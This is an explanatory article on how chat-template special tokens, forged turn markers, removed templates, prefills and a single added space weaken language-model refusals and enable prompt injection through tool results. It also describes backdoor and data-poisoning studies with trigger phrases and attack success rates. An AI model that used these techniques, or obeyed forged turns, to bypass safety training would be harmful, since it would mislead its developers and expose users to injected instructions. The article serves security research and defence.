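# Why chat-format tokens make effective jailbreaks without anyone having planted a weakness

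## Chat templates, special tokens and what an attacker controls

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Alibaba's Qwen produces its replies by extending a list of numbers. The software around the model turns the whole conversation into that list and adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. People who forge, remove or alter those markers can often get a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers call an input with that effect a jailbreak. These jailbreaks don't depend on a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that somebody trained into the model on purpose. The markers are part of the normal design of chat models, and the weakness appears in models whose developers were trying to make them safe.

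### From messages to one sequence

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its id. *Key Concepts*, from the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". The model then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each id and computes only with vectors, not letters.

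Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Nothing in this loop involves a question, an answer or a speaker. Developers train the model to hold a conversation through instruction tuning, which is further training on dialogues that all follow one fixed pattern, the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running such models, says that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". The pattern is a convention that varies from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but the first puts a pair of instruction tags around the user's messages and the second labels each speaker.

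Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the template for a single question as a formula:

$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

Here $b$ is the marker that starts a turn, $r_1$ the user's role, $m$ the user's message, $e$ the marker that ends a turn and $r_2$ the assistant's role; $\oplus$ means "followed by". The formula stops at $r_2$ because the model's reply comes next.

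Qwen's documentation gives a harmless example. The system message, which sets the model's behaviour, is "You are a cat." The user's message is "hello". Qwen uses a template called ChatML, and when the model starts generating its reply, its input consists of the pieces below, in order, plus some line breaks.

| | Piece | What it is | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn-start marker | reserved token | template |
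| 2 | "system" | role name, in ordinary text | template |
| 3 | "You are a cat." | system message | whoever built the application |
| 4 | turn-end marker | reserved token | template |
| 5 | turn-start marker | reserved token | template |
| 6 | "user" | role name, in ordinary text | template |
| 7 | "hello" | user's message | user |
| 8 | turn-end marker | reserved token | template |
| 9 | turn-start marker | reserved token | template |
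| 10 | "assistant" | role name, in ordinary text | template |

Rows 9 and 10 open an assistant turn and leave it empty. Hugging Face warns that without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Researchers call rows 8 to 10, which sit between the user's last word and the model's first, the post-instruction tokens. The model ends its reply with its own turn-end marker, and the software stops there.

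Other templates are more complex. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, use a format called "harmony". OpenAI's guide to it lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The format also splits the assistant's output into channels, one for its reasoning and another for the final answer. The result is still one flat list of tokens. In the guide's example, where the question is 2 + 2, the model's output begins with token 200005, which marks a channel, then the ordinary token for the word "analysis", then 200008, which marks the start of the content.

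### One marker, two encodings

Ids like 200005 are reserved tokens, which the tokenizer sets aside for structure. Ordinary text should never produce them. According to Qwen's documentation, the vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 are for text. The other three mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn.

Each reserved token also has a written form, a short string of characters that anybody can type. ChatML's turn-start marker is twelve characters long. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that those characters can reach Qwen3 as the single reserved token or as six subwords, the ordinary fragments the tokenizer would use for any other odd string. Both versions decode to the same text. The request, the served text and the audit log look identical, but the model receives different token IDs and therefore different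 vectors.

An attacker can type a chat marker into a message, but the operator's tokenizer, which runs on the server, determines whether the model receives it as one reserved id or several ordinary ones. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, showed this with Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, where the marker for the assistant's turn becomes id 32001 by default and six smaller ids when a particular tokenizer setting is on. He complained that many implementations failed to keep the two apart. Two years later, Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, common software for serving open-weight models. They placed the markers inside ordinary user messages and tool results, and the model received all of them as reserved ids.

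### Instructions and data in one channel

A single list of tokens holds the structure of the conversation, the instructions the model should follow and the material it should only read. An agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a mailbox, also reads what those tools return. Qwen3's template puts the result of a tool call inside a user turn, between a pair of tags, and the documentation describes tool results as "special user messages". A stranger's web page therefore reaches the model under the same role name as the user's own messages. OpenAI's format gives tools a separate role, which has the lowest priority, after system, developer, user and assistant. But the model has to apply this order itself, using only the tokens.

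According to Willison's post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the habit of parsing special tokens in input strings equivalent to SQL injection, an attack familiar to security engineers. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own query.

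David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. He argues that a language model can't keep the two separate because it only predicts the next token. He prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick, and advises builders to limit what it can do.

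Both can be right because they address different layers. Karpathy's complaint is about the tokenizer, which is ordinary software. The SQL comparison holds for reserved ids, since a tokenizer can always prevent untrusted text from being encoded as them, much as a parameterised query prevents input from being run as SQL. It doesn't extend to the model, which still receives the same characters as subwords and may treat them as a turn boundary. When Zhan and colleagues encoded forged markers as subwords, the attacker's instruction still succeeded in between 11% and 90% of trials, depending on the model and the kind of attack.

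### Three positions for an attacker

How much of the list an attacker gets to write varies a great deal, and the possible attacks vary with it.

Somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own machine writes all of it. They can pass in ids directly and ignore the template altogether, which is the point Jiang and colleagues build on: the template is a rigid format for the model, but nothing obliges the user to follow it. They describe two attacks. In a format mismatch the attacker leaves out the markers or swaps in another model's template. In a message overflow the attacker's text runs on past the end of the user's turn into the assistant's, which adds one term to the ordinary prompt $x$:

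$$x' = x \oplus s$$

The extra $s$, usually called a prefill, holds the first few words of the reply the attacker wants, and the model continues from there. Prefills also have legitimate uses, and Hugging Face's library has a setting for them. A developer can, for instance, begin a reply with the opening of a data file and have the model complete it. The same setting can prefill the model's reasoning. An attacker in this position can also forge whole turns by any speaker, using the real reserved ids. Such an attacker could also retrain the model, so format attacks add fairly little to what they can do. These attacks are more interesting for what they reveal about the safety training.

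A customer of a hosted service sends strings, and the server wraps them in the template, which usually rules out the format mismatch attack. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues ran that attack against GPT-3.5 but could not try it on Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude models because the programming interfaces did not allow it. They ran the overflow attack on all four hosted models in their test. A customer can also type marker strings into the message to try to forge a turn. Whether these strings become reserved ids depends on the operator. A server with vLLM's default behaviour lets them through, while some hosted services reject any message that contains one. Customers do not see the ids, so it is hard for them to know whether the strings were converted.

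An attacker has the least control when they can write only a document or tool result that somebody else's agent will read. In Zhan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker writes the text of one tool result and does not control the system prompt, the user's task, the list of tools or the server's settings. They cannot remove the template or fill in the start of the real reply, because the server adds the closing markers after their text. Their remaining option is to forge a turn by writing a passage inside the tool result that looks like the end of that result and the start of a new message from someone with more authority. This attack requires no access to the model, and its victim is a user who did nothing wrong.

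### Jailbreak and prompt injection

That last case is usually called prompt injection, a term Willison coined by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2024) objected that people kept using it for jailbreaks. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two attacks by their target. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection targets an application, and an attack only counts as prompt injection if it relies on the application joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it, which safety training would not teach a model to refuse.

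Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security, a security vendor, reports in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two standard threat catalogues, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction is worth keeping for format tokens because the same forged turn can serve either purpose, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. For example, Zhan and colleagues measured whether agents obey a smuggled instruction, and a model might well obey one and still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

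### Attack success rate

Nearly all the measurements in this field are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The least reliable part of this measure is the test used to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Jiang and colleagues scored each reply in two ways, first by checking it for stock refusal phrases and then by using a separate model, Llama-Guard-2, to judge whether it was harmful. With the markers removed, the success rate against the open-weight model Vicuna was 90.6% on the first test and 40.4% on the second. Readers can't correct for this by simply discounting phrase-check results, because for one of the overflow attacks on Gemini the phrase check gave the lower rate, 70.2% against 83.5%.

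The largest gap comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% under a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Of 50 Vicuna replies they examined, 31 had only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% figure is plainly far too high, but 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either, because they had no human labels to check the stricter judge against.

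Better judges exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same replies, which people had already labelled. The best, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed attacks in the larger of two datasets. Judges that gave a single overall verdict agreed with people noticeably less often. Even a decent judge can mislead a comparison, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains with a short formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate one should expect to measure is

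$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Should those two error rates differ between models, equal weaknesses will look unequal; in the paper's worked illustration, two systems with the same true rate come out at 0.46 and 0.6. Format attacks seem rather exposed to this. A model that has lost its usual template may ramble or continue the user's message, and a phrase check will count either one as a success.

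Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt works with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt gets to about 60% in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no attack, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% by the phrase check and 50% by the stricter judge.

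Scoring is more mechanical for attacks on agents than for jailbreaks. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool results containing hostile instructions, Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent's next output called the tool the attacker had named. AgentDojo, another benchmark, lets the agent finish its task and then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Neither requires a judgment about what is harmful, so these figures are easier to compare with each other than jailbreak rates are, although calling a tool is a less demanding criterion than achieving the goal.

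## How ordinary training makes format tokens act like triggers

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model from one behaviour to another. People plant triggers by controlling what appears together in the training data. Instruction tuning also pairs certain tokens with certain behaviours many thousands of times, although the people who run it don't intend to create triggers.

### Planting a backdoor

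*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Suppose someone fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. In some training examples, they put an odd phrase before the question and change the answer to agree with the user. The finished model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but if the phrase appears and the user suggests Quito, the model answers Quito. A tester would have to guess the phrase to notice anything wrong.

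The same method can switch off refusals. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful questions answered with refusals, and harmful questions that ended with a trigger phrase and had harmful answers. With 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, a model they picked at random complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar phrase, so it had learned the trigger fairly precisely. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, because the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned examples in a training set of 24,500 were enough to make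 the attack succeed on more than 90% of triggered requests.

The refusals in the training data help tie compliance to the trigger. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), an experiment with 400 poisoned and 400 clean harmful instructions, calls the outcome "an explicitly conditional policy" in which the model refuses by default and complies when the trigger appears. The two groups differ only in the trigger, so nothing else in the input predicts which answer follows.

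Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how much can depend on this contrast. They told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Earlier work had found that such lists can pass a trait from one copy of a model to another. They kept only replies that were plain lists, so the data contained no German words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ten conversational questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, without the other users'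 lists, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

They offer a regression model as a possible explanation. In simplified form, the strength of the German habit is

$$s = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,x_{\text{trigger}}$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Every poisoned list contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the data fix only the sum of the two weights. Clarke and colleagues argue that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, then assigns most of the habit to the task. It stays with number lists and doesn't show when Michael asks for a short story. A clean list contains the task without the name and without the habit, which pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero and leaves $w_{\text{trigger}}$ to account for the German. Contrast isn't always necessary, though. Google's Gemma-3-4b, trained on 100,000 poisoned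 lists and no clean ones, reached 74.0% in one run.

### What instruction tuning rewards

For ordinary instruction tuning, a developer takes a dialogue and runs the chat template over it. In the cat example above, this gives the ten pieces in the table, then the reply the model should learn (perhaps "Meow"), then a turn-end marker. Call everything before the reply $x$ and the tokens of the reply $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on. The standard loss, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* also uses to plant its backdoor, is

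$$\ell = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the reply before token $k$. Training adjusts the parameters to make this number smaller, which means making the desired reply more probable. The sum usually covers only the assistant's tokens, an arrangement that developers call loss masking. The model incurs no loss for failing to predict the user's message or the markers around it. The turn-end marker after the reply does count, because the model has to learn to stop.

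Even with masking, the model still receives the other markers as part of $x$, and each update changes how $x$ affects the reply. The developer therefore trains the model on what to do after an assistant marker without ever training it to judge whether the marker belongs there.

The questions and answers in a training set vary enormously, but the same few marker ids come directly before every reply. Refusals use the same template. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, mixed 2,483 harmful questions and safe answers into a set of maths problems, they used one template for both the harmful questions and the maths problems. So the model practises refusing almost exclusively in sequences that have the markers in their usual places.

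Judging by the regression model, this account may have a problem. If every example contains the markers, nothing in the set can separate their influence from that of other constant features, such as the fact that somebody is asking for something. The contrast would have to come from elsewhere, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. Before instruction tuning starts, the model has learned from a vast amount of text without chat markers, in which a question may be followed by an answer, ten more questions or a change of subject. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues did not test chat markers. If it is right, a model's tendency to refuse should depend partly on the markers and partly on the harmful content of the request.

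Measurements on unmodified models are consistent with this. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to three small instruction-tuned models and removed parts of the template. Without the labels that identify the user and the assistant, the attack success rate rose from 17.69% to 48.75% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 12.18% to 22.31% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 11.56% to 17.81% for Gemma-2-2B. Most requests still failed on every model. Oddly, removing the whole template raised Qwen's rate less, to 32.13%, than removing only the role labels.

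Nothing in this procedure teaches a model to check who wrote a marker. The developer's software writes every marker in the training data, so system markers appear in exactly the examples where the developer opened a system turn, just as the number task and the name Michael always occurred together in the poisoned lists. The loss depends on $x$ and $y$, and $x$ contains no record of who supplied each token.

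If a forged marker arrives as a reserved id, the model could detect it only from oddities in the surrounding text. If it arrives as subwords, a model could learn to treat it as plain text, but it would need examples in which a user types a marker and the correct response is to ignore it. Ordinary dialogues contain hardly any.

### How far chat markers resemble a backdoor

Other experiments confirm that a format can become a trigger without anyone choosing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless chat. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code alone makes models misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. With the mixtures, bad answers to the standard test questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1,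 even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as a Python string, which resembles the layout of the code examples, the rates reached 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in training. These were the same questions, and they had nothing to do with programming.

The researchers included the insecure code deliberately, but nobody designed the Python layout as a cue. It worked as one because it distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Murray and others traced unintended behaviours in frontier models to training data that mixed formats and styles.

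Chat markers and planted triggers are both reliable cues, because a particular kind of behaviour nearly always followed each of them in training. A model with either weakness behaves normally unless someone puts the cue where it doesn't belong, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

Format tokens act most like backdoor triggers in forged turns, where the attacker adds a marker and gets behaviour that belongs to another speaker's turn. The resemblance is weaker in format mismatch attacks, where the markers are missing. A backdoored model refuses until its trigger appears, whereas an ordinary chat model refuses partly because the markers are present, so it refuses less often without them.

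Someone who plants a trigger attaches a specific harmful behaviour to it, whereas the behaviours attached to chat markers are ones the developer wanted, such as answering the user, stopping at the end and giving weight to the system message. An attacker has to find a way to turn these behaviours to a harmful purpose. A planted trigger is useful only while it stays secret, but attackers already know the chat markers because model developers publish them so that other people can write software for their models.

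The most practical difference is that a developer would want to remove a planted trigger but not the effect of chat markers. Removing the trigger does the product no harm, whereas a model that ignored chat markers would have no signal for when to reply or whose instructions to follow. Planted triggers vary in how hard they are to remove. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to switch to German on seeing a trigger, then cut the success rate below 30% with about 100 corrective examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor in 0.1% of the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model survived three later stages of training. The trigger still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts, although this result comes from a single training run.

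*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a real backdoor with a confusingly similar name. An attacker adds a few lines of code to the template file that comes with an open-weight model. When a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, the code inserts the attacker's text ahead of the system prompt. The attacker deliberately sabotages the software around the model and doesn't need to change the model's training.

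### Changing the template used in training

If behaviour becomes attached to the format in which a model learns it, changing the training template should change how safe the model is. Lyu and colleagues found in 2024 that it does. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems, and varied the template in both training and testing. They then sent the models 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned models. The safety prompt is a system message that tells the model to be helpful and safe.

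| Maths training | Tested in plain text | Tested with chat markers | Tested with markers and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| in plain text | 40.08 | 7.83 | 0.42 |
| with chat markers | 34.08 | 11.00 | 1.08 |

Training the model on maths in plain text made it 28 percentage points less safe in plain text but only 5 points less safe with chat markers. Adding the markers back made it refuse most requests again, with no change to its weights.

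More surprisingly, attacks succeeded more often when Lyu and colleagues used the safety prompt in both the maths training and the test (18.08%) than when they added it only for the test (1.08%). Presumably thousands of maths problems under the safety prompt had taught the model to treat it as the usual introduction to a helpful answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar gap, 27.00% against 4.50%. Leaving the prompt out of training lowered Llama's maths accuracy from 33.51% to 30.00%.

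In the last row of the table, training on maths with chat markers raised the success rate by 8 points with chat markers and by 22 points in plain text, which the maths training had not used. This doesn't fit the idea that training affects only the format it uses.

Budathoki and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern two years later in their main experiment, which was on distillation. A small student model learns from reference answers and from the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to each token. They paired students and teachers from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and used about 11,400 harmless instructions. All the students had already had safety training. One version of each student learned in its own chat template, and another learned in a plain format with headings such as "Instruction" and "Response".

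Before distillation, Gemma complied with 16.04% of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark when they were sent in the chat template. Distillation in the chat template raised this to 51.36%, while distillation in the plain format raised it to only 19.18%. When Budathoki and colleagues sent the requests in the plain format, the rate was 19.92% before distillation, 71.51% after chat-template distillation and 40.99% after plain-format distillation. For Llama and Qwen, the changes in the chat template were much smaller but in the same direction on this benchmark. Training in the chat format weakened refusals in both formats, whereas the effect of training in the plain format was almost entirely limited to plain-format requests.

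One explanation is that a model learns to refuse in the chat format, and its refusals in plain text carry over from there. Training on harmless chat examples would then weaken the refusals at their source, while training on harmless plain-text examples would only teach the model to comply in plain text. Budathoki and colleagues suggest something close to the first effect, that repeated training on harmless chat-formatted replies may overwrite the association between role tokens and refusal.

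But the students trained in the plain format may have refused more because they had learned less. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.35 to 30.18 with the chat template, but only to 23.63 with the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues reply that a plain-format Llama student had a worse utility score than a Llama model fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher, yet complied with more HarmBench requests, at 29.81%. That figure looks like an outlier, since the plain-format Llama student scored about 12.5% with two other versions of the distillation loss. It is also the one clear exception to the lopsided pattern. The tests in the other format are better evidence against this explanation, because they show that the plain-format students did learn to comply with harmful requests, mostly in the format they had trained on.

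The paper is less convincing on whose template matters. Budathoki and colleagues gave the student and the teacher different formats and concluded that the student's is the main cause. For Gemma, however, using the chat template for the student alone raised the SORRY-Bench rate by only about 2 points, compared with 35 when both used it, so nearly all of the damage required the formats to match. A student may learn little from a teacher that was given the prompt in another format, but this comparison includes no utility scores to show whether that happened.

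Both papers recommend training in one format and deploying in another. Lyu and colleagues suggest leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards, which has little downside. Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in a plain format and serving the model in its chat template. They acknowledge that this is unusual in practice and that nobody has tested it beyond harmless instruction data. Based on their utility scores, a developer who followed this advice with Gemma would also lose most of the improvement distillation was meant to bring.

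## Why refusals depend on the expected format

Someone who runs an open-weight model may be able to undo many of its refusals by changing only the format of the prompt, without modifying the weights.

### Removing the template or replacing it

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues measured this with the 520 requests in AdvBench, a test set written to provoke many kinds of harmful reply. They tried three changes to the template around each request: removing every marker and role name, replacing the template with ChatML, and replacing it with Vicuna's, a plain layout with a capitalised role name before each message. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply according to Llama-Guard-2, one of the two tests they used. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

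| Format of the prompt | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model's own template | 3.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| all markers removed | 40.4 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Vicuna's template | – | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 77.7 |
| ChatML | 37.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | – |

Removing the markers took Llama-3-8B from 0.0% to 50.0%, while replacing them with another model's template took it only to 1.5% with Vicuna's template and 0.2% with ChatML.

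Llama 3 refused as usual when prompted in ChatML, which suggests that not every departure from the training format breaks safety training. Its tokenizer has no reserved ids for ChatML's markers and splits each into several subwords. Apart from the role names, a ChatML prompt therefore contains none of the format tokens that Llama 3 saw in its chat training. But the prompt is still laid out as a conversation, with a labelled user message, a marker for the end of that message and a label for the assistant. That layout was apparently enough for Llama 3 to refuse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers from one template to another. Mistral complied less often in the other two templates than in its own.

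Two models in the table don't fit that conclusion. Vicuna did nearly as badly in ChatML as with no markers, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse in Vicuna's template than with none. A model's refusal rate in its own template doesn't predict how it will do in another, since Vicuna refused more reliably than Mistral when each used its own. The tokenizer doesn't explain the difference either. Vicuna and Llama 2 share a vocabulary and split ChatML's markers the same way, yet their rates were 37.9% and 3.3%. They also share a base model, so the difference must come from their chat training. Jiang and colleagues describe Llama 2's safety training as strong. Refusals may carry over to other formats only after a lot of such training, though this is a guess based on five models.

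To see how the attack affects the model's predictions, Jiang and colleagues took harmful replies to 50 requests and compared their probability with and without the markers. Over the first ten tokens, removing the markers raised it by a factor of about $10^{10}$ on average. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The probability of a sequence is a product,

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{10}\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{10}p(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

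so a tenfold increase at each token would be enough to produce it. A few requests with enormous ratios can also pull up an average of this kind.

Removing the chat template can have a large effect when combined with another attack, even if it has little effect alone. Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 12.7% of requests when its template markers were removed. With the markers in place, the rate was 7.3% for prompts from GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak prompts automatically. When Jiang and colleagues used GPTFuzzer and removed the markers, the rate was 83.3%.

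### One extra character

A much smaller change to the format can have a similar effect. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this during another experiment, when they accidentally left a single space after Vicuna's template, just before the reply begins, and the model started answering harmful requests. They then tested the added space on eight small open-weight models with 100 requests from AdvBench. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. When they checked 80 replies by hand, this method had classified 74 of them correctly.

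| Model | Normal template (%) | With a space added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues count the attack as a success on six of the eight models. Four would be a fairer count, because Falcon already answered most of the requests and a rise from 15 to 21 in 100 on another model could easily be chance.

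Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows it, so a space rarely gets its own token. They ran the eight tokenizers over 10,000 samples of web text and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. A model whose prompt ends with such a space should therefore tend to continue with a number, often the first item of a list, and a numbered list is a natural way to start giving instructions. Consistent with this, none of the models began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the extra space.

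Llama 2 seems to have resisted the attack because its chat training taught it to begin every reply with a space, so the added space matched what the model would have produced anyway. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions with a space in front of each training example, and another on the same examples without the space. The space attack succeeded 23% of the time on the first copy and 99% on the second. Attacks that added punctuation instead still worked on the first copy.

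So the extra space, unlike a missing marker, adds a cue from pretraining that competes with the refusal. Both act at the end of the prompt, around the post-instruction tokens. Three studies from 2025 looked inside models to find out what happens there.

### How the last few tokens gather the decision

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the sequence and updates it layer by layer. Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that position and the ones before it, then takes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions, called their "values".

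Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the only chat-format tokens that can carry information about the user's message are those after it, called post-instruction tokens. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, suspected that safety training teaches models to rely too heavily on what these tokens have gathered. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They matched harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and measured, for each attention head, how the weights at the last position differed between the two:

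$$\delta_R=\alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}-\alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\alpha_R$ is the average total attention weight on region $R$, which is either the user's instruction or the template tokens after it. On harmful requests, a group of heads in every model shifted a good deal of weight from the instruction to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a question about green tea, but to the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

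Attention weights alone are weak evidence, because a head can give weight to a position without much effect on the output. Leong and colleagues therefore gave a model a harmful request and, as it processed the last position, replaced the values from either the template or the instruction with values from a harmless request. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to estimate from the resulting vector whether the model was going to comply. The probe was 98.7% accurate in cross-validation. Replacing the template's values in a small number of heads moved the estimate a long way towards compliance. Replacing the instruction's values did little, and in most of the models a wide gap between the two effects remained even as they replaced values in more heads.

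Researchers also altered the values at the template positions while the models replied to harmful requests from HarmBench. The attack success rate rose considerably, even though the users' words stayed the same.

The same template tokens follow every message, so any information they carry about a particular request must have come from the message itself. Leong and colleagues identified the last place this information passes through before the reply, but the model may have registered that the request was harmful much earlier. Their probe can't show whether it did, because they built it from the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. A high score could mean that the model takes the request to be harmless or that it will answer regardless.

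### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed only the post-instruction tokens from the chat template. On AdvBench, this cut the refusal rate from 100.0% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3.

Jiang and colleagues' phrase-check results for the same two Llama models allow a rough comparison. Removing the whole template lowered the refusal rate by about 64 percentage points in Llama 3 and about 17 in Llama 2. Removing only the closing tokens lowered it by 37 and 15 points. If the two set-ups are similar enough to compare, the closing tokens account for more than half of the drop in Llama 3 and most of it in Llama 2.

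Zhao and colleagues next compared the model's internal vectors at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At each position, they computed the average vector for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then took the requests that the model had got wrong and checked which average each was closer to:

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

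Here $h$ is the vector for the request, each $\mu$ is one of the averages, and $\cos$ measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. A harmful request that the model accepted should have a positive score if the vector mainly encodes harm, and a negative score if it mainly encodes refusal.

The models' representations of harmful requests that they accepted were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of other accepted requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. So the models mostly represented harm at the first position and their decision at the second, and they answered some requests that they had represented as harmful.

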